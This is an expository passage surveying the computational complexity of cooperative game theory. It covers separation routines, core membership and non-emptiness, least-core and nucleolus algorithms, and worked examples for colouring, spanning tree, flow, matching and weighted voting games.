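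A graph can have exponentially many independent sets, so writing down the dual program is no longer practical, and we need a separation routine again. The routine has to find an independent set whose payments total more than 1, which amounts to finding a heaviest independent set. That problem is NP-hard. Maximising an arbitrary linear function over the payments that satisfy the independent-set limits is also NP-hard, by the 1981 result on weighted fractional colouring.

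The same 1981 paper solves the problem for perfect graphs. A clique is a set of vertices that are all neighbours of each other, so each needs its own colour. A graph is perfect if the number of colours needed equals the size of the largest clique, both in the whole graph and in any graph left after deleting vertices. Charging 1 to each member of a largest clique then gives a core allocation, because no independent set contains two of them.

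Testing membership requires finding a heaviest independent set in a perfect graph. Applying the ellipsoid method directly to this problem is circular. The problem's inequalities require each clique to contain at most one chosen vertex, and separating over them means finding a heaviest clique. A clique is an independent set in the complementary graph, which joins two vertices exactly when the original graph does not. The complement of a perfect graph is also perfect, so the separation problem is again to find a heaviest independent set in a perfect graph.

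Grötschel and colleagues avoid the circularity by optimising over matrices. They consider symmetric matrices B whose diagonal adds up to at most 1, with uᵀBu ≥ 0 for every vector u and b_ij = 0 whenever i and j are neighbours. The largest possible sum of the entries of B is Lovász's theta number. An independent set of size k gives a matrix with sum k, by putting 1/k in every entry whose row and column both belong to the set and 0 elsewhere. So theta is at least the size of the largest independent set. It is at most the optimum of the linear program with the clique inequalities. For the ring of five, the largest independent set has size 2, theta is √5 and the linear program's optimum is 2.5. In a perfect graph, all three are equal.

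Separation is easy for these matrices. If B is not positive semidefinite, some vector u has uᵀBu < 0, so B violates the inequality uᵀBu ≥ 0, which is linear in the entries of B. Since theta is an integer for a perfect graph, an approximation with error below ½ determines it. The algorithm then goes through the vertices, deleting each one whose removal leaves the optimum unchanged, until only a largest independent set remains. The method also handles vertex weights, which a membership test needs.

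For decades, every known polynomial-time algorithm for colouring all perfect graphs used methods of this kind. In *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Coloring Perfect Graphs Based on Walk Counting*, Ahmadi, Kothari and Tang (2026) avoid them by counting weighted walks. They assign a positive weight p₀ to every pair of vertices, reduce the weight of pairs that are not neighbours, and give each vertex a loop of weight 1 + p₀. If the graph has a clique of size k, the largest eigenvalue of the resulting matrix is at least 1 + p₀k, since the reductions do not affect pairs inside the clique. The ratio between the total weights of long closed walks of two consecutive lengths is a good estimate of this eigenvalue, so a low ratio proves that there is no such clique. The algorithm keeps adjusting the weights to find such a proof. Ahmadi and colleagues hesitate to say that they have solved the open problem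 of finding a "combinatorial" algorithm, because the term has no accepted definition.

A colouring game can have a nonempty core even when its graph is not perfect. One example is the graph with eight vertices in a ring and edges between those two or three steps apart. It is not perfect, because its largest clique has three vertices but it needs four colours. No independent set has more than two vertices, so charging each vertex ½ gives a core allocation. But the game restricted to some smaller coalitions has an empty core. Deng and colleagues show that a colouring game is totally balanced, meaning that every such restricted game has a nonempty core, exactly when its graph is perfect.

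A covering game can be easy even when its core has exponentially many constraints. Suppose the players are the edges of a connected graph, and v(S) is the smallest number of forests (edge sets without cycles) that cover S. The core then limits each spanning tree to a total payment of 1, and a greedy algorithm checks these limits quickly by finding the tree with the largest total. *Prime Partitions of Matroids and Matroid Covering Games* (Liu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) studies these games for matroids, which generalise the forests of a graph. The relaxation's optimal value is the largest ratio |T|/r(T) over edge sets T, where r(T) is the size of the largest forest in T. The number of forests needed is always this ratio rounded up, so the core is non-empty exactly when the ratio is an integer. For example, a triangle has ratio 3/2 and an empty core, while the complete graph on four vertices has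 ratio 2 and a core in which each of the six edges pays ⅓.

Liu and colleagues also replace the exponentially long list of constraints with a short one. Their algorithm groups the players into blocks. Everyone in a block pays the same, and some blocks must pay at least as much as others. Players who belong to no set with the largest ratio pay nothing.

### When earnings do not add up

The integrality theorem assumes that a coalition earns the sum of what its activities earn separately. *Full characterization of core for nonlinear optimization games* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) allows any earnings function f under which activities never earn more together than separately. Let c_i be what activity i earns by itself, and let L again be the optimal value of the linear relaxation with these numbers. The core is non-empty exactly when v(N) = L, and it is then the set of optimal dual solutions.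 The earlier proof still works because adding the inequalities for several activities gives at least what those activities earn together.

But an integer optimal solution of the relaxation no longer guarantees a nonempty core. Suppose two players can each earn 1 alone but earn nothing if both are active. Then v(N) = 1, while the relaxation has an integer optimum with both players active and L = 2. The core is empty because each player must receive at least 1.

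The result also covers activities that can be carried out in part, and a version with equations instead of inequalities implies the Bondareva–Shapley theorem. Du and colleagues apply it to a game in which each player is a vertex of a graph, and a coalition chooses some of its members and earns 1 for each edge between them and the rest of the graph. A single vertex can earn 1 for each of its edges, so the players together demand twice the number of edges. The grand coalition can earn at most the number of edges, so the core is empty unless the graph has no edges. It can always earn at least half the number of edges, so the players never demand more than four times v(N). In large complete graphs, the ratio of their demands to v(N) approaches four.

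In another example from Du and colleagues, some pairs of edges in a matching game conflict, and a coalition that uses both edges of such a pair pays a penalty. They prove that deciding whether the core is non-empty is NP-hard, even if the players form two groups and each player can partner only with someone in the other group. Without conflicts, such two-group games always have a non-empty core. The dual program is the same as before and easy to solve, so finding an allocation in the core is easy if the core is known to be non-empty. The hard part is determining whether the players can earn L without using both edges of any conflicting pair.

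## When finding a violated coalition is hard

In the matching game with conflicting edges, the only difficulty is computing v(N). In many other games, the value of any single coalition is easy to compute, but finding a violated one among the 2^n coalitions is NP-hard.

If v(N) is easy to compute, the equivalence theorem turns a fast search for violated coalitions into a fast way to decide whether the core is empty and to find a core allocation. So when non-emptiness is hard to decide, the search must be hard too. The converse is false, because in some games it is easy to write down a core allocation but hard to test whether a given allocation is in the core. The table gives an example of each combination in this section and the earlier ones.

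| Finding a violated coalition | Deciding whether the core is non-empty | Finding a core allocation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| easy | easy | easy | matching games |
| easy | hard | easy if there is one | matching games with conflicting edges |
| hard | trivial, always non-empty | easy | spanning tree games |
| hard | hard | easy if there is one | highway games with losses |
| hard | trivial, always non-empty | hard | buyer-supplier games with a hard purchasing problem |
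| hard | hard | hard | colouring games |

In the buyer-supplier games of Dimitrov and Plaxton, the payoffs in any core allocation add up to M − c(U), where c(U) is the cost of the cheapest structure. Subtracting that total from M gives c(U), so if c(U) is hard to compute, finding any core allocation is hard too.

### Spanning tree games

Suppose villages want to connect to a power station, and we know the length of a cable between any two places. The players are the villages, and v(S) is the length of the shortest tree that connects the villages in S to the station without passing through other villages. This is a cost game, so a core allocation charges no coalition more than v(S). Standard algorithms compute v(S) quickly for any S.

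Bird's rule, from 1976, gives a core allocation. It charges each village for the first cable on its path to the station in a shortest tree for all the villages, so the charges add up to the tree's length, v(N). No coalition S pays more than v(S), the length of a shortest tree for S alone. Adding the cables that the other villages pay for to this smaller tree connects everyone, because each village outside S can follow its original path until it reaches either S or the station. The total length, v(S) + x(N∖S), must therefore be at least v(N) = x(N), which gives x(S) ≤ v(S).

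Granot and Huberman, who proved this in 1981, also warned that such allocations may be unacceptable in practice. For example, if one main cable leads to the station, the village at its end pays for all of it, even though every village uses it. The villages may therefore prefer another allocation and want to know whether it is in the core. Faigle, Kern and colleagues proved in *On the Complexity of Testing Membership in the Core* (1997) that this question is coNP-complete.

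The proof again uses the exact cover problem, here with 3q elements and k triples, of which q must cover all the elements. Each element and each triple becomes a village, and there are two more villages, a hub and a gatekeeper. The cables have these lengths:

| Cable | Length |
|---|---|
| element to a triple that contains it | q + 1 |
| triple to hub | q |
| triple to gatekeeper | q + 1 |
| hub to gatekeeper | q + 1 |
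| gatekeeper to power station | 2q − 1 |

The distance between any other two places is the length of the shortest route along these cables. A shortest tree for everyone connects each element to a triple, each triple to the hub, the hub to the gatekeeper and the gatekeeper to the station. Its length is 3q(q + 2) + kq. We charge each element q + 2, each triple q, and the hub and the gatekeeper nothing. These charges add up to the length of the tree.

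Let D be a set of triples that covers all the elements, and consider the coalition of the elements, the triples in D, the hub and the gatekeeper. Leaving out the other triples lowers both the payments and the cost by q per triple, so this coalition pays what it costs. If it also drops the hub, it saves a cable of length q + 1, but each triple in D must connect to the gatekeeper, which costs 1 more than connecting to the hub. The coalition without the hub therefore gains q + 1 − |D| by leaving. This gain is positive only if D has at most q triples, and q triples can cover 3q elements only if they do not overlap. No other kind of coalition can gain, so the allocation is outside the core exactly when there is an exact cover.

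With q = 2, let the triples be {1,2,3}, {3,4,5} and {4,5,6}. The elements pay 4 each and the triples 2 each, for a total of 30. The elements, the gatekeeper and the triples {1,2,3} and {4,5,6} pay 28 in total, but their tree has length 3 + 6 + 18 = 27. If we replace the last triple with {1,5,6}, every cover needs all three triples. The villages without the hub then pay 30 for a tree of length 30, and the allocation is in the core.

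By the equivalence theorem, no polynomial-time algorithm can optimise an arbitrary linear function over the core of these games unless P = NP. *Note on the Computational Complexity of Least Core Concepts* (Faigle, Kern and Paulusma, 1999) uses the same graph to show that finding an allocation in the least core, which lies inside the core here, is also NP-hard.

### Flow games with larger capacities

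When every arc in a flow game has capacity 1, a shortest-path computation tests membership in the core. With larger capacities, several routes can share an arc, and this test can miss a violated coalition. Suppose an arc A of capacity 2 leads from the source to a junction, and three arcs B, C and D of capacity 1 lead from there to the destination. The maximum flow is 2. If each arc gets ½, every route from source to destination gets 1, which is all it can carry. But A, B and C together get 1.5 and can carry 2, so this allocation is not in the core.

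A violated coalition may therefore consist of many routes, none of which is violated on its own. *On computational complexity of membership test in flow games* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2002) proved that deciding whether an allocation lies outside the core is NP-complete. A core allocation is still easy to find by paying each arc of a minimum cut its capacity, which in the example gives 2 to A. *Membership for core of LP games and other games* (Fang, Zhu and colleagues, 2001) had already proved the same hardness result for flow games, linear production games and Steiner tree games. It also showed that testing total balancedness is NP-hard for Steiner tree games.

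### Three partners instead of two

Sanità and Verberk's separation routine works only when each player can have at most two partners. Biró and colleagues proved that when players can have three, testing core membership is coNP-complete, even in two-group games in which every edge is worth 1.

The proof starts from the problem of finding a cubic subgraph, in which every vertex has exactly three edges. This problem is NP-complete even in bipartite graphs. The proof takes a bipartite graph with n vertices and gives each vertex five new companions. Each vertex and its companions form two groups of three, with all nine edges between the groups. Each player can have up to three partners, so the best arrangement uses all the new edges and earns 9n. Each original player receives 3/2 − 1/n and each companion receives 3/2 + 1/(5n), again a total of 9n.

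If the original graph has a cubic subgraph, the players in that subgraph earn 3/2 each by themselves, which is more than they receive. If the graph has no cubic subgraph, a set S of original players earns at most 3|S|/2 − 1. These players receive 3|S|/2 − |S|/n, which is at least as much because |S| ≤ n. Adding companions does not help a coalition, since the companions receive slightly more than they can contribute.

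In general graphs the core can be empty, and Biró and colleagues left open whether non-emptiness is hard to decide with three partners. Aziz and Csáji report that later work showed it is coNP-hard, even with unit weights. The same threshold appears in the model of international kidney exchange, where non-emptiness can be decided in polynomial time if each country owns at most two vertices, but is coNP-hard to decide with unit weights if countries can own three.

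### Repeated trades and the knapsack problem

In another version of the game, two players can use the edge between them several times. *On the Core of the b-Matching Game* first considers a single seller who can make C trades in total, including up to c_i with customer i, each worth w_i. Testing an allocation is easy here, because it is in the core exactly when no payoff is negative and no customer gets more than the group would lose without them.

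For payoffs with some other total, finding out whether any coalition is violated is NP-complete. The proof encodes the knapsack problem, where item i has weight c_i and value a_i, and the question is whether items of total weight at most C can be worth more than A. Let each trade with customer i be worth a_i + 1, and set the payoffs to

- A for the seller, and
- c_i(a_i + 1) − a_i for customer i.

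A customer who makes all c_i trades brings in a_i more than their payoff. A customer who makes fewer brings in at least 1 less than their payoff, so a coalition does better without them. For the seller and a set of fully served customers, the excess is the total value of their items minus A. A violated coalition exists exactly when the knapsack can hold items with total value greater than A.

These games are a natural example where separation is fast when x(N) = v(N) but cannot be fast for every x unless P = NP. The proof then adds two players with very valuable trades, whose payoffs bring the total to exactly v(N) without creating any new violated coalitions. Core membership is therefore coNP-complete for games with two groups of players. It is also coNP-complete to recognise the core allocation that maximises the smallest payoff, then the next smallest, and so on.

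### Highways that lose money

In Deng and Papadimitriou's highway game, non-emptiness is as hard as membership once highways can lose money. For any allocation, the excesses of S and N∖S add up to

v(S) + v(N∖S) − v(N),

which is minus the total income of the highways between the two sides. If that income is negative for some S, then S or N∖S is violated under every allocation, and the core is empty. If it is never negative, the Shapley value, which splits each highway's income equally between its two cities, is in the core. So the core is non-empty exactly when no cut has negative total weight, and the Shapley value is in the core whenever anything is.

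Finding a negative cut is NP-complete because the maximum cut problem reduces to it. Given a graph on n vertices with non-negative weights that add up to C, the maximum cut problem is to decide whether some cut weighs more than K. The reduction reverses the sign of every weight and adds two new vertices, joined to each old vertex by an edge of weight C and to each other by an edge of weight K − nC. A cut that separates the new vertices contains exactly n edges of weight C, so it weighs K minus the weight of the cut in the original graph. This is negative exactly when the original cut weighs more than K. A cut that keeps the new vertices together is never negative, since it contains edges of weight C and the reversed weights add up to −C.

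### One hidden coalition

The proofs so far assume that P and NP differ. A lower bound without this assumption holds for algorithms that have no access to the graph or any other description of the game and can only query the value of one coalition at a time.

Let n be an even number of at least 4, and choose a coalition H of exactly n/2 players. Define the game as follows:

- v(N) = 1,
- H and every coalition of more than n/2 players other than N are worth 1/2 + 1/n, and
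- all other coalitions are worth 0.

Under the equal split, each player gets 1/n. A coalition of more than n/2 players gets at least 1/2 + 1/n, which satisfies its constraint, but H gets only 1/2, which violates its constraint. If H were worth 0 like the other coalitions of its size, the equal split would be in the core. The two games differ only in the value of H, so an algorithm that has not queried H cannot distinguish them. In the worst case, it must query every coalition of size n/2. There are about 1.4 × 10^11 such coalitions for n = 40 and about 10^29 for n = 100. Choosing queries at random does not help much, since an algorithm that queries half of these coalitions still misses H half the time.

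Deciding whether the core is empty takes just as many questions. The average payment to a coalition of n/2 + 1 players is 1/2 + 1/n under any allocation, and each of these coalitions has a value of exactly that amount. A core allocation must therefore pay each of them exactly 1/2 + 1/n. Replacing one member with an outsider then never changes a coalition's payment, so all players have equal payoffs. The equal split is the only possible core allocation, and H rules it out.

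This game is superadditive, and adding players never lowers a coalition's value, so these two properties do not guarantee a fast test. Convex games do have a fast test, because submodular minimisation needs the values of only polynomially many coalitions.

### Approximate separation

At the equal split, H's excess is only 1/n, or 2.5% of the total for 40 players. Finding a coalition with at least half the largest excess is no easier than testing membership in the core. If the largest excess is positive, so is half of it, so such a routine would find a violated coalition whenever one exists. Approximation becomes useful when the core is empty and the aim is to keep the largest excess small.

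*Approximating the Least Core Value and Least Core of Cooperative Games* (Schulz and Uhan, 2013) studies cost games in which a player adds at least as much cost to a large coalition as to any smaller one inside it. Such costs, called supermodular, arise from congestion, for instance when several firms run their jobs on one machine. The core is empty unless each coalition's cost is the sum of its members' individual costs. An authority may still want the firms to share the machine, for example because each additional machine pollutes. Let z be the smallest possible value of the largest complaint x(S) − v(S). Then z is the smallest fee for leaving that would make some allocation stable.

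An allocation with no complaint above 2z is easy to find. Suppose the players arrive in any order and each pays the cost they add. Because costs are supermodular, every coalition S then pays at least v(S), so no complaint is negative. In any allocation, the complaints of S and N∖S add up to v(N) − v(S) − v(N∖S). This sum is at most 2z, because each complaint is at most z at the best allocation. Since neither complaint is negative under the arrival charges, neither can exceed 2z.

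If serving either of two players alone costs 1 and serving both costs 4, the arrival charges are 1 and 3, so the second player's complaint is 2. Charging each player 2 would lower the largest complaint to 1, a difference the guarantee allows.

The arrival charges do not give z, so Schulz and Uhan estimate it using a routine that approximately finds the coalition with the largest complaint. If the routine is accurate to within a factor ρ, they can estimate z to within a factor of 2ρ. With known algorithms for maximising submodular functions, the estimate is within a factor of 6, or 4 if the algorithm makes random choices, and a refinement of the method improves this to 3. *Sharing Supermodular Costs* (2007) shows that estimating z to within any factor below 17/16 is NP-hard for these games in general.

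In one class of scheduling games, the Shapley value is easy to compute and minimizes the largest complaint, but computing that minimum, z, is NP-hard. For these games, Schulz and Uhan can approximate z as closely as desired in polynomial time.

### Collecting less than the full cost

If the players do not have to cover the whole cost, one can require only that no coalition pays more than it would alone. In 2010, Alberto Caprara and Adam Letchford developed this approach for games in which v(S) is the optimal value of an integer program, such as the cost of the cheapest delivery route through the customers in S.

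One method uses linear inequalities a·z ≥ b(S) that hold for every possible plan z for a coalition S, where b(S) is the sum of one number b_i for each member. Each inequality gets a non-negative weight, chosen so that the weighted sum of the left-hand sides never exceeds the cost of the plan. Each player then pays the weighted sum of their numbers b_i. The total charge to S, x(S), equals the weighted sum of the right-hand sides, so it is at most v(S), the cost of S's cheapest plan. This holds for every coalition, even if v(S) is too hard to compute. A linear program finds the best weights.

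In the earlier game with three streets and three junctions, each street needs a camera at one of its two ends. Giving each of these three inequalities a weight of ½ charges every street ½, for a total of 1.5, but the two cameras cost 2. The stronger inequality that the three streets need at least two cameras in total also holds, but it cannot be used to set the charges. However the cost of 2 is divided, some pair of streets would be charged at least 4/3, although one camera, at a cost of 1, is enough for any pair.

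Someone outside the group has to pay whatever the charges do not cover. A shortfall does not prove that the core is empty, because with stronger inequalities the charges might cover more.

### Sampling coalitions

In 2015, Maria-Florina Balcan, Ariel Procaccia and Yair Zick proposed using the values of a random sample of coalitions to look for allocations that most coalitions accept. Testing a given allocation with such a sample is simple. If at least 1% of coalitions are violated, the chance that 1,400 independent samples miss all of them is at most 0.99^1400, which is less than one in a million.

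An allocation can be found by minimising x(N) subject to the inequalities of the sampled coalitions and the single players. This takes a larger sample than testing a given allocation, because the payoffs depend on the sample. By a theorem of Marco Campi and Simone Garatti on linear programs with random constraints, (2/ε)(n + ln(1/δ)) samples are enough to ensure that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of violated coalitions is at most ε. For 100 players, ε = 1% and δ = one in a million, this takes about 22,800 samples, compared with about 10^30 coalitions.

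If the minimum total is above v(N), the core is certainly empty, because no allocation of v(N) can satisfy even the sampled coalitions. If it is at most v(N), distributing the difference among the players gives an allocation that, with high probability, at least 99% of coalitions accept. The core may still be empty, as it is in the game with the hidden coalition, where a sample of this size would almost certainly miss H.

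The 99% also depends on how one draws the coalitions. If all coalitions are equally likely, nearly all samples from 100 players have between 30 and 70 members. Fewer than one in 10^26 is a pair, even though pairs are the coalitions most worth checking in a matching game.

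## Computing the least core and the nucleolus by repeated optimisation

The players have to agree on one division of v(N) even when the core is empty or contains many allocations. The least core consists of the allocations that minimise the largest excess. It is never empty, and it lies inside the core whenever the core is non-empty. It can still contain many allocations, and the nucleolus is a specific one of them.

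### The least-core program

The least core is the set of optimal allocations in the linear program

minimise ε subject to x(N) = v(N) and x(S) ≥ v(S) − ε for every coalition S other than the empty one and N.

Let ε₁ be the optimal value. If ε₁ is positive, the core is empty. If ε₁ is negative, every coalition can receive at least −ε₁ more than it could earn alone.

We separate a point (x, ε) from the feasible region by finding the coalition with the largest excess at x. If its excess is above ε, it gives a violated inequality, and otherwise the point is feasible. This is the membership test for the core with ε in place of 0. A routine that returns an arbitrary coalition with positive excess may not be enough, because that excess could be below ε.

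The search must skip the empty coalition and N, because their excess is always 0 and including them would prevent ε from becoming negative. As with convex games, it is enough to find, for every pair of players i and j, the coalition with the largest excess among those that contain i but not j. Any routine that finds the largest excess over all coalitions can be used for this. We move a large sum M from player i's payoff to player j's, which leaves the total unchanged. This raises the excess of every coalition with i but not j by M and lowers that of every coalition with j but not i by M. If M is large enough, the routine returns the coalition we need for that pair.

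In the triangle matching game, where each pair can earn 1 and the core is empty, adding the inequalities for the three pairs gives 2x(N) ≥ 3 − 3ε. Since x(N) = 1, ε is at least ⅓, and the equal split achieves this value. At ε = ⅓, each pair must receive exactly ⅔, so each player receives ⅓ and the least core is a single point. An exit fee of ⅓ is therefore enough to keep every pair in the group, compared with the outside payment of ½ needed to make the core non-empty.

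### From the least core to the nucleolus

In the four-player matching game with pairs worth 3, 4 and 3, the two outer pairs together earn all of v(N), so no allocation makes both their excesses negative. Therefore ε₁ is 0, and the least core is the whole core.

To choose among these allocations, we list each one's excesses from largest to smallest, leaving out the empty coalition and N. The nucleolus is the allocation whose list has the smallest first entry, with ties broken by the smallest second entry, and so on. David Schmeidler introduced it in 1969 and proved that there is always exactly one. If two allocations shared the best list, each coalition's excess at their midpoint would be the average of its excesses at the two allocations. The midpoint's list would then be better, unless every coalition had the same excess at both. In that case every player would have the same payoff at both,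 so the allocations would be identical.

(Some authors consider only allocations that give each player at least what that player can earn alone, and call the version without this condition the prenucleolus. The two agree when the core is non-empty.)

A sequence of linear programs finds the nucleolus. Call a coalition fixed on a set of allocations if it receives the same total at all of them. Let P₁ be the least core. For r = 2, 3, …, program r is to

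minimise ε subject to x ∈ P_(r−1) and x(S) ≥ v(S) − ε for every coalition S that is not fixed on P_(r−1),

and P_r is the set of its optimal allocations. The sequence stops when only one allocation is left.

In the four-player game, the outer pairs {1,2} and {3,4} are fixed on P₁. The coalitions {1}, {4} and {2,3} have excesses x₂ − 3, x₃ − 3 and 4 − x₂ − x₃. These add up to −2, so the largest is at least −⅔, with equality only if x₂ = x₃ = 7/3. No other unfixed coalition has a larger excess at this point, so the second program's only optimal solution is the nucleolus, (⅔, 7/3, 7/3, ⅔).

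Each program fixes at least one more coalition. Otherwise, every unfixed coalition would have an excess below the optimal ε at some optimal allocation. At the average of these allocations, all the unfixed coalitions would have excesses below ε, so ε could be lowered further. The dimension of P_r therefore drops with each program. Since the allocations form a space of dimension n − 1, at most n programs are needed. Kopelowitz proposed such a sequence in 1967, and Maschler, Peleg and Shapley published the version with at most n programs in 1979.

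### Leaving out the fixed coalitions

From the second program on, finding the largest excess no longer solves the separation problem. In the four-player game, the ordinary routine keeps returning {1,2} or {3,4}, whose excess is 0 throughout the core, but the second program requires the largest excess among the other coalitions. Listing the fixed coalitions and skipping them is not practical in general. If 100 players form 50 pairs and each pair's total is fixed, every union of pairs also has a fixed total, so there are about 10^15 fixed coalitions.

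We can represent each coalition as a vector with a 1 for each member and a 0 for every other player. The fixed coalitions are then exactly those whose vectors lie in a certain linear subspace L. A basis of L has at most n vectors, so it gives a short description of the fixed coalitions. The separation problem is to find the largest excess among coalitions whose vectors lie outside L.

Könemann and Toth (2020), in *A General Framework for Computing the Nucleolus Via Dynamic Programming*, show that avoiding a subspace can turn an easy problem into an NP-hard one. A shortest path from one point to another in a directed graph is easy to find. But if we exclude the subspace of vectors that are 0 on one arc, the path must use that arc. We then need two paths that do not overlap, one to the start of the arc and one from its end, and deciding whether such a pair exists is NP-complete.

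We don't need to know all of L. The algorithm in *Computing the Nucleolus of Weighted Voting Games in Pseudo-polynomial Time* (Pashkovich, 2018) keeps a record of fixed coalitions, starting with N, and adds one new coalition per program. Each program leaves out only the coalitions that are linear combinations of those on the record. Some fixed coalitions may remain in the program and stop ε from falling, but the record still grows by one. Once the record contains n linearly independent coalitions, it determines every player's payoff.

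### Balancing pairs of players

One way to avoid the subspace is to compare players in pairs. The surplus of player i against player j is the largest excess of any coalition that contains i but not j. It measures how strongly i can threaten to leave without j. The prekernel is the set of allocations at which the two players in every pair have equal surpluses against each other. The nucleolus always lies in both the prekernel and the least core.

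In *On the computation of the nucleolus of cooperative games*, Faigle, Kern and Kuipers (2001) show how to find an allocation in both the least core and the prekernel in polynomial time, provided the largest excess at any given allocation can also be computed in polynomial time. Their algorithm combines the ellipsoid method with Maschler's procedure, which moves money between players until their surpluses balance. If the prekernel contains exactly one core allocation, the algorithm returns the nucleolus.

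The four-player game meets this condition. In the core, player 1's surplus against player 2 is x₂ − 3, attained when player 1 leaves alone, and player 2's surplus against player 1 is 4 − x₂ − x₃, attained when player 2 leaves with player 3. Setting these equal gives 2x₂ + x₃ = 7. By symmetry, the same condition for players 3 and 4 gives x₂ + 2x₃ = 7, so x₂ = x₃ = 7/3, as before.

In *Computing an element in the lexicographic kernel of a game* (2006), Faigle, Kern and Kuipers replaced the transfers with another sequence of linear programs, which minimise the largest surplus, then the next largest, and so on. There are only n(n − 1) surpluses, or 9,900 for 100 players, so the algorithm can list the pairs it has already settled. Every program needs only the ordinary routine for the largest excess. However, the result need not be the nucleolus, because the game's 2^n − 2 excesses contain more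 information than its surpluses.

### Weighted voting games

In a weighted voting game, each player has an integer weight, and a coalition earns 1 if its total weight reaches a quota and 0 otherwise. Computing the nucleolus is NP-hard, and so is even deciding whether it gives a particular player a payoff of zero. No polynomial-time algorithm can therefore approximate the payoffs to within a constant factor unless P = NP. The proofs use very large weights, so they don't cover games with small weights, such as a parliament where each party's weight is its number of seats.

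In *Computing the nucleolus of weighted voting games*, Elkind and Pasechnik (2008) proposed handling the fixed coalitions by counting them. In the separation step for program j, a subroutine computes the j largest distinct excesses at the current allocation and the number of coalitions with each. The algorithm compares the first j − 1 excesses and counts with those it stored from earlier programs. If they match, the coalitions must be the same as before, and the jth excess shows whether any other coalition violates its inequality.

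The subroutine adds the players one at a time. For the first k players and each possible total weight, it keeps the j smallest distinct payoffs to coalitions of that weight and the number of coalitions that receive each. A coalition of the first k players either leaves out player k or adds player k to a coalition of earlier players, so the subroutine builds each new list from two old ones. If no weight exceeds W, there are at most n³W entries, which is a billion for 100 players with weights up to 1,000. The algorithm is pseudo-polynomial, meaning that its running time is polynomial in n and W but not in the number of digits of W.

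Pashkovich reports that Tamás Solymosi found a gap in the proof. Nobody had shown that the final program has only one solution, so the algorithm may stop before it reaches the nucleolus. Elkind and Pasechnik's sequence sets aside only the coalitions whose inequalities hold with equality at every optimal allocation, but a coalition can be fixed without meeting this condition.

For example, suppose players 3 and 4 can earn 20 together, adding a third player doesn't change this, and all four can earn 23. Coalitions without both 3 and 4 earn nothing. In the least core, ε₁ is −1, players 1 and 2 get 1 each, and players 3 and 4 share 21. The excess of {1,2} is therefore fixed at −2. In the next program, {1,2} prevents ε from falling below −2, and the split between players 3 and 4 is still undetermined. That program does not reduce the dimension of the solution set, so the argument that n programs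 are enough fails.

Pashkovich closed the gap with the record of fixed coalitions. The difficulty is making the player-by-player computation recognise coalitions outside the span of the record. A coalition is outside the span exactly when its dot product with some vector orthogonal to the record is not 0, but the partial products can take too many different values to tabulate.

The solution is to calculate with remainders. Vectors of zeros and ones are linearly independent exactly when they are independent modulo at least one prime from any list of log₂(n!) or more primes. If they are independent, some determinant is a non-zero integer of absolute value at most n!, so the primes on the list cannot all divide it. For 100 players, 525 primes are enough, and the first 525 are all below 4,000. For each prime p and each test vector, the table now needs to store only the smallest payoff for every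 combination of total weight and remainder modulo p. Any coalition whose final remainder is not 0 lies outside the span.

Könemann and Toth extended this to every game in which a suitable dynamic program finds the coalition with the largest excess. A dynamic program builds solutions from those of smaller subproblems, and adding the remainders increases its running time by only a polynomial factor. Their main new example is the matching game in which players can have several partners, on graphs of bounded treewidth (a measure of how far a graph is from being a tree). On general graphs, computing the nucleolus of these games is NP-hard if players can have three partners.

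### Matching games

For ordinary matching games, in which each player has at most one partner, the complexity of computing the nucleolus was open for about twenty years. Deng and Fang conjectured in 2008 that the problem was NP-hard. Könemann, Pashkovich and Toth gave a polynomial-time algorithm in *Computing the Nucleolus of Weighted Cooperative Matching Games in Polynomial Time*, which disproves the conjecture unless P = NP. They avoid the search for unfixed coalitions by writing every program in the sequence with a short list of inequalities. The n + m inequalities for players and edges already make this possible when the core is non-empty, so the new work concerns games with an empty core.

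A matching is universal if the players it covers have excess ε₁ at every allocation in the least core. Edmonds's description of matchings by linear inequalities shows that the graph contains disjoint groups, each with an odd number of players, such that for any choice of one player to leave out of each group, some universal matching covers exactly the remaining members of all the groups.

It follows that all players in a group gain or lose the same amount between any two allocations in the least core. For any two players u and v in the same group, there are two universal matchings that differ only in which of the two players they leave out. Both matchings cover coalitions with fixed totals, so x(u) − x(v) is also fixed.

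The paper's example is a ring of five players. The two edges at player 1 are worth 2 and the other three are worth 1, so v(N) = 3. The whole ring is one group, and for each player there is a universal matching that leaves out only that player. Moving from one least core allocation to another would change all five payoffs by the same amount. Their total is fixed, so none of them can change, and the least core is the single allocation (7/5, 2/5, 2/5, 2/5, 2/5), where each coalition of four players has excess 2/5.

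If the least core contains more than one allocation, the later programs maximise the gap t between ε₁ and the next excess. Only three kinds of inequality are needed, each for players or edges that are not yet fixed:

- a player receives at least t,
- the two ends of an edge that does not lie inside a group receive at least its weight plus t, and
- the two ends of an edge in a universal matching receive at most its weight minus t.

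The last condition comes from removing the edge from its matching. The remaining players form an unfixed coalition, so their excess must be at least t below ε₁. The algorithm still uses the ellipsoid method to find a point in the relative interior of the least core, then determines the groups from that point.

### Flow games with public arcs

In a flow game with public arcs, players own some arcs of a network, anyone can use the others, and all capacities are 1. Public arcs can make the core empty. For example, if a public arc leads to a junction from which two private arcs with different owners lead to the destination, either owner can earn 1 alone, but together they also earn only 1. An earlier algorithm for the nucleolus, by Potters, Reijnierse and Biswas, requires a non-empty core. In June 2026, *Flow Games with Public Arcs* removed this requirement.

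The paper first proves a general theorem. A polynomial-time algorithm computes the nucleolus if

- there is an exact polynomial-time separation routine for the least core,
- every v(S) is a rational number with a bounded number of digits, and
- for any allocation x in the least core and any subspace L that contains the vector of N, a polynomial-time routine finds the largest excess among coalitions outside L.

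The algorithm runs in time polynomial in n and the bound on the digits. In each round, the exact equivalence between separation and optimisation gives the optimal ε and all the equations that hold on P_r, and these equations determine the next L.

The optimal values do not keep getting longer from round to round, even though each one becomes part of the next program. To show this, the proof combines the first r programs into a single system with a separate variable for each ε. This system has at most 2n variables, and its coefficients are 0, 1 and −1. The optimal values are coordinates of one of its corners, so Cramer's rule bounds their length regardless of the number of rounds.

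For flow games, the third condition takes the most work. Take a coalition outside L and the private arcs that its best flow uses. If this set of arcs is also outside L, we can drop the coalition's other arcs without lowering its excess, since no payoff in the least core is negative. If the set is in L, one of the unused arcs must be outside L, and it is enough to keep that one. We therefore need to search both for a flow plus one unused arc, which is an ordinary minimum-cost flow problem for each arc, and for the best flow whose private arcs form a set outside L.

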